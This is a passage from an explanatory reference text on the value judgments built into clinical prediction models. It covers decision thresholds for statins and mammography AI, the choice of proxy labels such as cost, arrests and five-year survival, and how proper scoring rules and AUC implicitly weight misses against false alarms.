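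*2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (Blumenthal et al., 2026) explains why the panel chose 3 percent. In trials, a moderate dose of a statin reduced heart attacks and strokes by about 35 percent. Among 100 people with a 3 percent risk, it would therefore prevent about one such event in ten years and cause about one case of diabetes. At higher risks, the heart attacks and strokes prevented outnumber the cases of diabetes caused, which the panel called a net benefit.

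The panel acknowledged that the two outcomes are not equally severe, but its calculation counts them equally. Someone who thinks a heart attack or stroke is twice as bad as diabetes would, by the same arithmetic, start considering statins at about 1.5 percent. Someone who strongly dislikes taking a daily pill might start well above 3 percent. Facts can inform the weighting. For example, the panel noted that almost everyone who develops diabetes on a statin was already close to the diagnosis, which suggests the drug does less harm than a count of cases implies. People who accept that fact could still weigh the outcomes differently.

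The panel also checked how many people the new threshold would affect. Among adults with no other reason to take a statin, about 25 million have a PREVENT risk of at least 3 percent, compared with 26 million who reached 5 percent on the old equations. Matching the old total makes sense only if that total was about right. The panel had some reason to think it was. The trials supported treatment from a risk of about 3 percent, and the panel's predecessors chose a 5 percent cutoff in 2013 because they suspected that the equations overestimated risk. Much of the change from 5 to 3 percent is therefore a factual correction. It did not change the equal weighting of heart attacks and diabetes, which is a value judgment.

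*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the new equations from that of the new thresholds. Switching to PREVENT at 7.5 percent removes 10.4 million adults from the group taking or recommended statins, and lowering the threshold to 5 percent restores 7.4 million. The net loss is 3.0 million, with larger reductions among men and Black adults. If doctors also prescribe wherever a statin is listed as reasonable in the guideline, the group grows by 20.8 million compared with the equivalent older criteria, mainly because of the 30-year criterion. The panel's decision about how far ahead to consider risk affected more people than the change of equations.

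### Whose threshold?

A guideline panel weighs the errors on behalf of millions of people. *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values* (Birch, Creel and colleagues, 2022) argues that software developers should not weigh them on behalf of patients. Its example is mammography, in which a radiologist reads a breast X-ray and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, typically a biopsy. Several AI systems produce a continuous score for the likelihood of cancer. A developer can show the radiologist that score, or hide it and have the software recommend recall above a fixed level, such as 70 percent.

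They object to the fixed level because women differ in how they weigh a needless biopsy against a missed cancer. By the formula, a woman who thinks a miss is as bad as 50 false recalls should want a recall at a risk of about 2 percent. A woman who thinks a miss is as bad as 10 false recalls should want one at about 9 percent. If both have a 5 percent risk, only the first should go back for tests. A single built-in threshold would give both the same advice, which would be wrong for one of them by her own standards.

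Birch and colleagues compare six ways of organizing the decision, which they call pathways.

| Pathway | What the AI provides | Who decides on recall | Do the patient's values count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A probability | Clinician | Yes |
| B | A recommendation tailored to the patient | Clinician, who can overturn it | Yes |
| C | A probability | Clinician | No |
| D | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Clinician, who can overturn it | No |
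| E | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | The AI alone | No |
| F | A recommendation tailored to the patient | The AI alone | Yes |

They favor A and B. Pathways C and D keep a clinician in the process, but neither ensures that the patient's values count. In C, the clinician gets a bare probability, as Jeffrey wanted, but knows nothing about the patient's values and has to guess them or apply their own. In D, the clinician signs off on a recommendation that already contains someone else's cost ratio.

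Birch and colleagues base their case against E and F on what people say they want. A Dutch survey found that the public did not support AI reading mammograms without a radiologist. Birch and colleagues also surveyed US patient-advocacy groups, where most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader and worried that uncertainty about their scans might be hidden from them. Members of such groups may not be typical patients, and their answers do not show that tailored thresholds would leave women better off. The argument from differing values is stronger because it does not depend on a survey.

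To learn a woman's values, a clinic could use a questionnaire like those that financial advisers give investors. It might ask whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a harmless tumor than risk missing a dangerous one. Birch and colleagues admit several difficulties with this:

- The wording of a question can change the answer, which psychologists call a framing effect.
- Many patients do not know about overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed them, so they cannot weigh it.
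- Some patients have no settled preference or will not state one, so the system still needs a sensible default.
- Clinicians may be unwilling or unprepared to use the answers.

The default threshold could matter more than the questionnaire, because if most women skip the questions, the developer or clinic that sets the default will still have decided how to weigh the errors for most of them.

### The cost of sharing a threshold

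Dominitz and Manski calculate how much people can lose by sharing a threshold. They divide patients into groups by observed characteristics and assume that a planner knows how good each outcome is for each group but not who is ill. They measure the loss as regret, the welfare lost compared with the choice the planner would make knowing each group's true risk, and they calculate the largest regret across all the risks that might be true. Welfare runs from 0, a state no better than death, to 1, perfect health.

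If the probabilities are correct and decisions for each group use that group's best threshold, regret is zero. If all groups share one threshold, the worst-case regret is the average distance between that threshold and the groups' best ones. Suppose two groups of equal size have best thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. A shared threshold of 0.2 gives a worst-case regret of 0.1. Ignoring the predictions and treating everyone would give 0.2, so the shared threshold is still worth using.

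The result reverses when the best thresholds for the two groups are 0.1 and 0.9. A shared threshold of 0.5 then gives a regret of 0.4, while treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second gives only 0.1 and requires no predictions. Patients who face the same medical decision will rarely have best thresholds this far apart, but the example shows that correct probabilities can lead to worse decisions than no predictions if the rule for using them is badly chosen.

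Dominitz and Manski also point out that a planner could keep a single threshold and adjust the scores instead. With a shared threshold of 0.2, the developers would add 0.1 to every score in the group whose best threshold is 0.1, and subtract 0.1 from every score in the group whose best threshold is 0.3. Every decision would then be the same as if each group had its own best threshold. But the scores would no longer be probabilities, and a doctor who read them that way would misjudge the risk in both groups.

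Their analysis partly supports Jeffrey's division of labor. If the probabilities are correct, the people who produce them do not need to know anyone's values. If the model is flawed, separating the two jobs can do harm, because an error matters only when it moves a patient across the threshold. For someone with a threshold of 0.10, reporting 0.08 instead of 0.12 changes the decision, but reporting 0.60 instead of 0.80 does not. Developers of an imperfect model therefore have good reason to ask which thresholds people will use. Planners may also be unsure how good each outcome is for a patient, for example because a questionnaire was unreliable. Dominitz and Manski think much of their analysis would apply to that case with small changes.

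### Does public screening need one threshold?

People who run publicly funded screening programs could object that a program needs the same threshold for everyone. Each recall uses radiologists' time that other women need and taxpayers fund. Two women with identical scans might also complain if only one got a biopsy. And comparing clinics by their recall rates would be harder if every patient had her own cutoff.

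The objection about cost is the strongest, and public insurers already act on it. German statutory health insurance used to cover statins for people without diseased arteries only if their ten-year risk was above 20 percent. *Statins for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease in Germany* estimates that a threshold of 7.5 percent would cost between 410 and 2,100 euros for each additional year of life in full health, and concludes that this is cost-effective at any age. The insurers' threshold was a judgment about how to spend shared money, which individual patients cannot make for themselves, but it did not oblige anyone above 20 percent to take the drug.

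Limited money and appointments therefore justify a minimum risk threshold but not a maximum one. A woman who wants a recall only at a higher risk than usual frees an appointment for someone else. One who wants a biopsy at a risk of 0.5 percent is asking others to wait longer or pay more, and the program can reasonably refuse. The fairness objection is weaker if both women had the same choice and understood it, since women with identical scans can already make different decisions about biopsy. A program could still compare clinics by recording each probability separately from the threshold applied to it.

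The best arrangement is probably a public default threshold that patients can raise freely but lower only to a funded minimum. The US statin guideline is a partial precedent, because it recommends treatment from 5 percent risk but leaves the decision between 3 and 5 percent to doctor and patient. A screening program that worked this way would still have to justify its default and its minimum to women who disagreed with them.

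## The choice of what to predict

A woman can set her own threshold for recall after a mammogram only if the software's score estimates her risk of cancer. If developers had trained the software to predict which women radiologists recalled in the past, a score of 5 percent would mean a 5 percent chance of recall. Developers choose what the software predicts before anyone chooses a threshold, and the people who later use the score usually can't change that choice.

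### What people want to know and what the records contain

Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly. They infer depression, for example, from a person's answers to a questionnaire. Health need and academic promise are also constructs, so developers who want to predict them have to train on something that existing records do contain.

Construct validity is how well a measure or predictor captures the construct its makers intended. Coston (2026) applies the idea to software in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. One of her examples is the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used inaccuracies in claims as a proxy. That label treats someone who misread a form the same as someone who lied.

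Ordinary testing tends to miss this problem because developers usually test a model against the same label they trained it on. A model could predict inaccurate claims almost perfectly and still be poor at finding fraud. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues point out in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that nobody can detect such errors from the recorded data alone. An auditor also needs to know how the records differ from what they are meant to measure.

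### Cost as a proxy for illness

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, so health systems use software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used tools. By industry estimates, health systems applied such tools to about 200 million people a year.

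Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the tool's inputs, scores and label, and what later happened to the patients. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For its program, the hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

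The tool used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs, and did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, later medical costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

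Both findings can be true because the health system spent about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also contribute. Whatever the causes, a tool that predicted cost accurately had to underestimate Black patients' needs.

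To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3 percent of patients accounted for. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
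| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all the outcomes reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first to the last, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The paper's larger and better-known increase, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which nobody could have known in advance, so the smaller increase is a better guide to what a new label alone could achieve.

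Doctors decided whether to enroll many of the patients, so they had a chance to correct the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Enrolling patients at random, at the same rate within each band of scores, would have given 18.3 percent, and by the researchers' test the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band would have given 26.9 percent. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrollment, so the doctors were not fully responsible for the result, but their review left most of the label's effect in place.

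The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. Changing only the label reduced the excess to 7,758, a drop of 84 percent.

*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) shows in more detail which patients the cost label failed. The audit used synthetic records released by the original researchers, so its figures don't describe real patients. It converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35, close to the observed average of 1.36. But predictions were 0.78 too low for a group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records,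 and too high for healthier groups.

About 49 percent of Black patients' records fell in the underrated group, compared with 33 percent of White patients' records. Within that group, the score also underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than White patients'.

Modenesi and colleagues then compared two models that differed only in their label. Switching the label from cost to health narrowed the gap between Black and White patients by 0.47 conditions. A gap of 0.13 remained overall, though they detected none within groups of similar patients. Unlike the health-trained model, the cost-trained model also overestimated women's conditions relative to men's, by 0.73, which an audit of race alone would have missed.

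### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Health records contained a better label than cost. Courts that want to predict offending often have no such alternative, because nobody records undetected crimes. Tools such as COMPAS are therefore usually tested against new arrests.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people released from jail in each of two districts commit another offense within two years. Police catch half of them in one district and a quarter in the other. A perfect predictor of arrest would give people an average risk of 15 percent in the first district and 7.5 percent in the second, although the two groups are equally likely to reoffend. A judge could correct each score by dividing it by the share of offenders whom police catch in that district, but would need to know that share.

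Coston notes that enforcement varies from place to place, and that police are more likely to arrest members of some groups even when underlying crime rates are the same. Developers could narrow the label to arrests for violent crime, which might reduce the effect of police discretion. But this would make the outcome rarer and so harder to predict, and ignore burglaries and other offenses that a court may care about.

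### How far ahead to count

A label also needs a time limit. Since March 2018, the UK has used a Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers from many deceased donors to patients on its elective waiting list. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* explains that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It estimates how long the patient would survive over the next five years with and without the transplant, and the difference is the benefit.

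The table shows median results from modeling the scores of 1,808 patients, using data from the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit. The two age groups had equally severe liver disease by the usual UK measure.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

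The older patients' predicted benefit is nearly twice as large. Some older patients could expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to meet the normal minimum for a transplant, but many younger patients had to become severely ill first. US and Eurotransplant programs, which rank patients mainly by how urgently they need a liver, did not favor either age group.

The five-year limit matters because nobody can be credited with gaining more than 1,826 days, however long they would live. Suppose a 35-year-old would live for three years without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live for one year without and 12 with. Over five years, the 35-year-old gains two years and the 65-year-old gains four. Over their whole lives, the 35-year-old gains 27 years and the 65-year-old gains 11. Removing the limit reverses their order even though the predictions of how long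 each would live stay the same.

Limited follow-up data are a good factual reason for a short limit, since predictions 30 years ahead would be much less reliable. Part of the age gap comes from the prediction that older patients will die sooner without a transplant. If that prediction is correct, their need is more urgent, but biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted it. The scheme has achieved much of what its planners wanted. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years and that survival after transplant did not worsen. Neither result shows whether the scheme gives enough weight to the decades that a younger patient might gain.

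### Outcomes that treatment has already changed

A patient's outcome depends partly on how doctors treated them, so a label such as "died within a year" means "died within a year, given the treatment doctors were using at the time". Ignoring this can make an accurate model dangerous.

Consider an invented hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain advanced cancer.

| | Deaths per 100 with radiotherapy | Deaths per 100 without it |
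|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors | 20 | 30 |
| Fast-growing tumors | 60 | 90 |

Developers train a model on the hospital's records, and it correctly predicts a 60 percent risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumors and a 20 percent risk for the other group. The doctors stop giving radiotherapy to anyone with a risk above 50 percent, because they want to spare patients a burdensome treatment if they will probably die anyway. As a result, 30 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumors die, although radiotherapy helped this group the most.

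The model now looks better by one common measure, the chance that a patient who died had a higher score than one who survived, counting ties as half. If the two risk groups are the same size, this rises from 0.71 to 0.85. A calibration check would show that 90 percent of the high-risk group died, not the predicted 60 percent. But if the developers respond by retraining the model on the new records, it will predict 90 percent and be perfectly calibrated, which will make withholding treatment seem even more reasonable.

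Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) call accurate models of this kind harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. To decide well, the doctors need to know each patient's risk both with and without radiotherapy. The risk without radiotherapy can't be estimated from the hospital's original records, because every patient received the treatment. Researchers would need a trial, or data from hospitals that treat similar patients differently.

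The UK liver score tries to predict survival with and without a transplant, but the care-management tool doesn't compare how patients would do with and without extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from that help, so a prediction of need is enough. That assumption may often be true, but a patient can be too ill for more appointments to make much difference.

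### When several labels are defensible

Sometimes no label is clearly the best. Lenders have to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default, and an employer hiring salespeople could predict sales, teamwork or customer satisfaction. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies how much such choices affect who gets selected. The term means that several reasonable labels, or combinations of them, lead to different selections.

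Suppose a care program has one place and three candidates, each with a predicted score for cost and for illness.

| Patient | Cost | Illness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |

Patient A gets the place if only cost counts, and patient C gets it if only illness counts. Patient B gets it if cost has about 43 to 57 percent of the weight. Some real tools combine predictions like this. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which helps decide which homeless people get housing first, adds together the predicted chances of inpatient mental health care, a jail booking and at least four emergency room visits.

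Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure multiplicity as the share of people whose selection depends on the weights. In the example, that is all three people. In the synthetic care-management records, it was nearly 5 percent of patients when they varied the weights on total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. When they kept one label and switched between models of nearly equal accuracy, selection changed for only about 1 to 2 percent. The choice of label therefore mattered more than the choice among good models for the same label.

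Their method also identifies people whose selection does not depend on the weights. When the program took the top 10 percent of patients, more than half of those selected would have qualified under any weighting. The hospital could justify helping them without deciding which of the three labels was best. For everyone else near the cutoff, it would need to justify its choice of weights.

### Testing for a forbidden target

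A model may predict something its developers would never have chosen as a label, such as race. Coston proposes a test for this based on discriminant validity, which requires that a measure not capture what it is not supposed to. A depression questionnaire lacks discriminant validity if it identifies anxiety just as well.

For the test, an analyst names at least one acceptable outcome and one that is forbidden. The analyst then recalibrates the model's score separately for each outcome, so that it predicts each as well as it can, and measures the errors. The model passes if its errors are reliably larger for the forbidden outcome than for the acceptable ones. Its score can have some correlation with race and still pass, because race may be related to the real outcome through past discrimination.

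Coston tried this on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed when gender was the forbidden outcome but not when race was. Race was the best-predicted of the four outcomes for 91 percent of students. A version trained specifically to hide race did not pass either.

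The result for race is weaker evidence than it appears, because 93 percent of the students in the data were white. A useless score, once recalibrated, would give every student a 93 percent chance of being white and a 50 percent chance of having grades above the median. Its average log loss, the error measure behind the 91 percent figure, would be about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades. Even a useless score would therefore appear to predict race better than grades, and it would be hard for even a good predictor of grades to have a lower error for grades than for race.

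The law school model still raises some concern. Its score separated white from non-white students much better (0.89) than it separated students with high first-year grades from those with low ones (0.63), on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This comparison does not depend on how many students were white.

Coston stresses that failing the test is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small to show a difference. Passing proves little about the label. She could not establish that COMPAS scores predict new arrests better than they predict being under 25, but even if she had, arrests might still be a poor measure of crime. The test also covers only the forbidden outcomes that someone has specified.

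### Is a bad proxy only a factual mistake?

Someone could object that these cases show bad measurement, not value judgments. A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients and uses cost to find them has misjudged how cost relates to illness. Better data would reveal the mistake, and everyone who shares the hospital's goal should then agree to change the label.

We can check this with the earlier test for value judgments, imagining that everyone has perfect records. With a complete record of crimes, nobody who wanted to predict offending would train on arrests, so the gap between arrests and offending is a factual problem. The problem in the radiotherapy case is also factual, because doctors who knew how each patient would fare with and without treatment would not withhold it as futile from the patients it helped most.

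The objection is also largely right about the care-management tool. After confirming the findings, its manufacturer did not defend the disparity and helped design a new label. The new label still serves a hospital that wants to find the sickest patients, even though a model trained to predict health is worse at predicting cost. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) makes a related point about the supposed conflict between accuracy and fairness. Giving up some accuracy in a model can make the decisions people reach with it both more accurate and fairer.

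Even a hospital with perfect records would have to decide what it means by "sickest". Counting chronic conditions, for example, gives high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a reasonable label in one respect, because the programs exist partly to save money. An insurer that cares mostly about savings and a doctor who cares mostly about suffering could agree on every fact and still want different labels. When records are imperfect, deciding whether a proxy is good enough also takes a value judgment.

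The liver score involves the clearest dispute about the goal itself. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes how UK planners used simulations to compare three goals: giving livers to the patients in greatest need, to those who would do best afterward, or to those who would gain the most years. They chose the last because it reduced deaths on the waiting list and saved the most years of life overall. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that there is still no consensus on whether benefit should count at all, and that some people are uncomfortable basing treatment on how long a patient will live afterward. Even with perfect forecasts of how many years each rule would save and for whom, planners would still have to choose between the rules.

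## Loss functions and performance metrics

Planners who agree on a goal and a label still need a formula for scoring predictions. Developers use a loss function to adjust a model during training and a performance metric to compare finished models. Sometimes one formula serves as both. If a patient deteriorates after one model gave her a 60 percent risk and another gave her 80 percent, the second prediction was closer. The hospital's records do not show how much those 20 points should count, or whether they should count as much as the difference between 1 and 21 percent.

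### What makes a score proper

Some loss functions give a wrong prediction a lower expected penalty than the correct one. Suppose a patient's true risk of deteriorating is 30 percent, and the penalty is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 if she deteriorates and 0 if she does not. A prediction of 0.3 has an expected penalty of (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.42. A prediction of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.3, so training on this loss function would push the model toward predicting that she has no risk.

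A loss function is proper if predicting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected penalty. The Brier score and log loss are two widely used strictly proper losses. The Brier score is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. For this patient, its expected value is 0.21 for a prediction of 0.3 and 0.30 for a prediction of 0. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual outcome.

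Both formulas reward the truth, but they rank wrong predictions differently, so choosing between them may not be a purely technical matter.

### A score as a sum of decisions

Consider someone for whom a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*. Because the two costs add up to 1, the threshold formula makes *c* this person's best decision threshold as well. The cost-weighted error of a prediction *q* is then:

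- *c* if *q* is above *c* and the patient does not deteriorate
- 1 − *c* if *q* is at or below *c* and the patient does
- 0 otherwise

At *c* = 0.1, for example, a false alarm adds 0.1 to the error and a miss adds 0.9. This error is a proper loss but not a strictly proper one, because any prediction on the correct side of *c* does equally well.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill showed in 1966 that proper losses are built from these simple errors, and Schervish gave the most general version in 1989. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, write the result as

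L(*y*, *q*) = ∫₀¹ L_c(*y*, *q*) ω(*c*) d*c*

Here *y* is the outcome, L_c is the cost-weighted error at *c*, and ω(*c*) is the weight on that cost level. Under mild technical conditions, every proper loss is a weighted sum of this kind, so choosing a proper loss means choosing the weight on each possible cost ratio.

We can check this for the Brier score by setting ω(*c*) to 1 everywhere. If the patient does not deteriorate, a prediction of *q* causes a false alarm for everyone whose *c* is below *q*. Their costs add up to ∫₀^q *c* d*c* = *q*²/2. If she does deteriorate, everyone whose *c* is at or above *q* misses her, and their costs add up to ∫_q^1 (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *q*)²/2. Each result is half the Brier score, so the Brier score weights all cost levels equally, with ω(*c*) = 2. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 when they state this result, but the omission doesn't change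 any rankings. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, avoid the problem by doubling the costs.

For log loss, the weight is 1 / (*c*(1 − *c*)), which is 4 at *c* = 0.5 and about 101 at *c* = 0.01, where a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Log loss puts slightly more weight on values of *c* between 0.01 and 0.10 than on those between 0.10 and 0.50, while the Brier score puts more than four times as much weight on the higher range as on the lower. Log loss thus emphasizes decisions about rare events with very serious consequences and, by symmetry, decisions that require near certainty.

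Whether the Brier score weights all thresholds equally depends on how we scale the costs of a miss and a false alarm. It does when the two costs add up to 1. If we instead fixed the cost of a miss at 1 and varied only the cost of a false alarm, the weights would fall as the threshold rose. The convention affects how we describe the weights but not how the score ranks models.

If a model gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, its log loss is infinite, however well it did on every other case. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, said this implies a "value judgment" that such an error is "an unforgivable sin", which he thought unacceptable. A hospital screening for a rare but deadly infection might disagree, since a doctor who is told that infection is impossible might not look for it.

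*Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives a more general result, that a loss is proper if and only if it is the loss of someone with some utility function who acts optimally on the prediction. This result is of limited use on a ward, because we can prove one direction by treating the announcement of a probability as the decision and the penalty as the resulting loss, and nobody there faces that decision. The threshold weights are more useful, because a hospital can compare them with how its own staff and patients weigh false alarms against missed cases.

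### How two losses can choose different models

Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients, whose true risks of having some disease are 0.01 and 0.5. Two models make different errors in estimating these risks. The table shows each model's excess loss, which is how much higher its average loss is than if it had predicted the true risks.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for the low-risk group (true risk 0.01) | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
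| Prediction for the high-risk group (true risk 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Excess Brier score | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Excess log loss | 0.018 | 0.010 |

Model 1 is about 100 times closer to perfect than model 2 on the Brier score, but model 2 does better on log loss. Model 1 is off by only about one percentage point, but it understates the risk a hundredfold.

Model 1's error matters only to people with thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.01. Suppose doctors have a cheap test for the disease and a threshold of 0.001, which means they consider a miss as bad as 999 needless tests. Of 1,000 low-risk patients, 10 have the disease. Testing everyone would mean 990 needless tests. Doctors who rely on model 1 test nobody and miss all 10 patients, which they would consider as bad as 9,990 needless tests.

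Model 2's error matters only to people with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.6, such as a surgeon who considers an operation worthwhile at a risk of 0.55 or more. If she uses model 2, she operates on all 1,000 high-risk patients, 500 of them needlessly. Operating on nobody would miss 500 patients with the disease, which by her standard is as bad as about 409 needless operations, so operating is the worse choice by a fairly small margin.

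Someone with a threshold of 0.2 would make the same correct decisions with either model. To choose which model to buy, the hospital needs to know the predictions, the outcomes, and which decisions its doctors will make using the predictions.

The ranking of real forecasts can reverse when the metric changes. Dimitriadis and colleagues compare predictions of solar flares in 2016 and 2017, using two metrics on which lower is better. The Korean Space Weather Agency's system had a better Brier score than one from Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). But the Korean system's log loss was infinite, because it gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred, while the Dublin system's was 0.587.

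Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, ranked 10 people who had each forecast the same 21 world events. The correlation between their ranks by the Brier score and by log loss was only 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One forecaster came third by the Brier score but last by log loss, after making several extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Earlier researchers had usually found that the popular scores gave similar rankings. With only 10 people, the correlation is imprecise, but it shows that the scores don't always rank forecasters similarly.

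### Accuracy and other measures at a single threshold

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it evaluates tools at only one cost level, *c* = 0.5. For rare outcomes, this can favor a tool that does nothing. The hypothetical ward tool from the start of this reference classified 929 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a tool that never sent an alert would classify 954 correctly.

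Accuracy can also hide large differences between probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) studies formulas for combining two estimates of the same thing. Given estimates of 0.3 and 0.8, several common formulas return values from 0.55 to 0.86. At a threshold of 0.5 these all become "yes", so they all have the same accuracy. A doctor who treats patients only above a threshold of 0.7 would treat under some formulas and not under others.

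Other measures also weigh misses against false alarms, but in a way that is harder to notice. The Youden index is the share of sick patients that a tool flags plus the share of healthy patients that it doesn't flag, minus 1. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that maximizing this index implies a threshold equal to the base rate. In the Yale hospitals, where 4.6 percent of stays involved deterioration, a miss would count as about 21 false alarms. On a ward with a base rate of 1 percent, it would count as 99, even though the harm to a missed patient is the same.

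Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures by whether they are proper and whether they either keep statistical performance separate from the costs of errors or account for those costs correctly. Only the F1 score failed both tests. It ignores true negatives, so it gives a tool no credit for sparing healthy patients an intervention. The Korean deterioration model's threshold of 60 out of 100 was based on the F1 score.

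### Can a metric avoid thresholds altogether?

People often avoid choosing a threshold by measuring only how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure, also used in the radiotherapy example, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that a patient who had the outcome scored higher than one who did not. Everyone who calculates it from the same data gets the same number, without having to state how bad each kind of error is.

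Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, showed that AUC uses cost weights anyway and takes them from the model. For a calibrated model and a base rate of *b*, the relationship is

AUC = 1 − (average cost-weighted error) / (2*b*(1 − *b*))

where the average takes each patient's score in turn as the threshold. If many patients score near 0.02, thresholds near 0.02 get a lot of weight.

Suppose a fifth of patients deteriorate. A model based on age gives nearly everyone a risk close to 20 percent, while one based on blood tests gives most patients 2 percent and the rest about 80 percent. The age model's AUC then mainly reflects errors when a miss is treated as 4 times as bad as a false alarm, and the blood-test model's AUC mainly reflects errors when a miss is treated as 49 times as bad, even though the hospital's view of how bad a miss is stays the same. Hand compares this to measuring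 two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person. He proposed the H measure, which applies the same distribution of these ratios to every model, with a standard default for researchers who have no view on what it should be.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reject Hand's charge that AUC is incoherent. They give a fuller argument in *Threshold Choice Methods* (2018), where they say that a model has no expected loss until we know how people will set its threshold. Their example compares model A (AUC 0.79, Brier score 0.33) with model B (AUC 0.67, Brier score 0.24). The table gives the expected loss when all cost levels are equally likely.

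| How people set the threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Equal to their own cost level | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a larger share of cases the worse a miss is | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B is better for people who read its scores as probabilities, while Model A is better for those who only rank cases by score and flag a chosen share. AUC suits this second use, which resembles a response team visiting as many of the highest-scoring patients as it can. Hand's criticism still applies when a doctor compares each patient's probability with a threshold, because AUC is a poor guide for that use.

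Van Calster and colleagues defend AUC for a narrower purpose, measuring how well a model separates patients with an outcome from those without. They say no AUC value is high enough to show that a model is useful. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant and had an AUC of 0.91 in a test on 894 women. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10 percent threshold that surgeons often use for advanced surgery.

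### Metrics in published research

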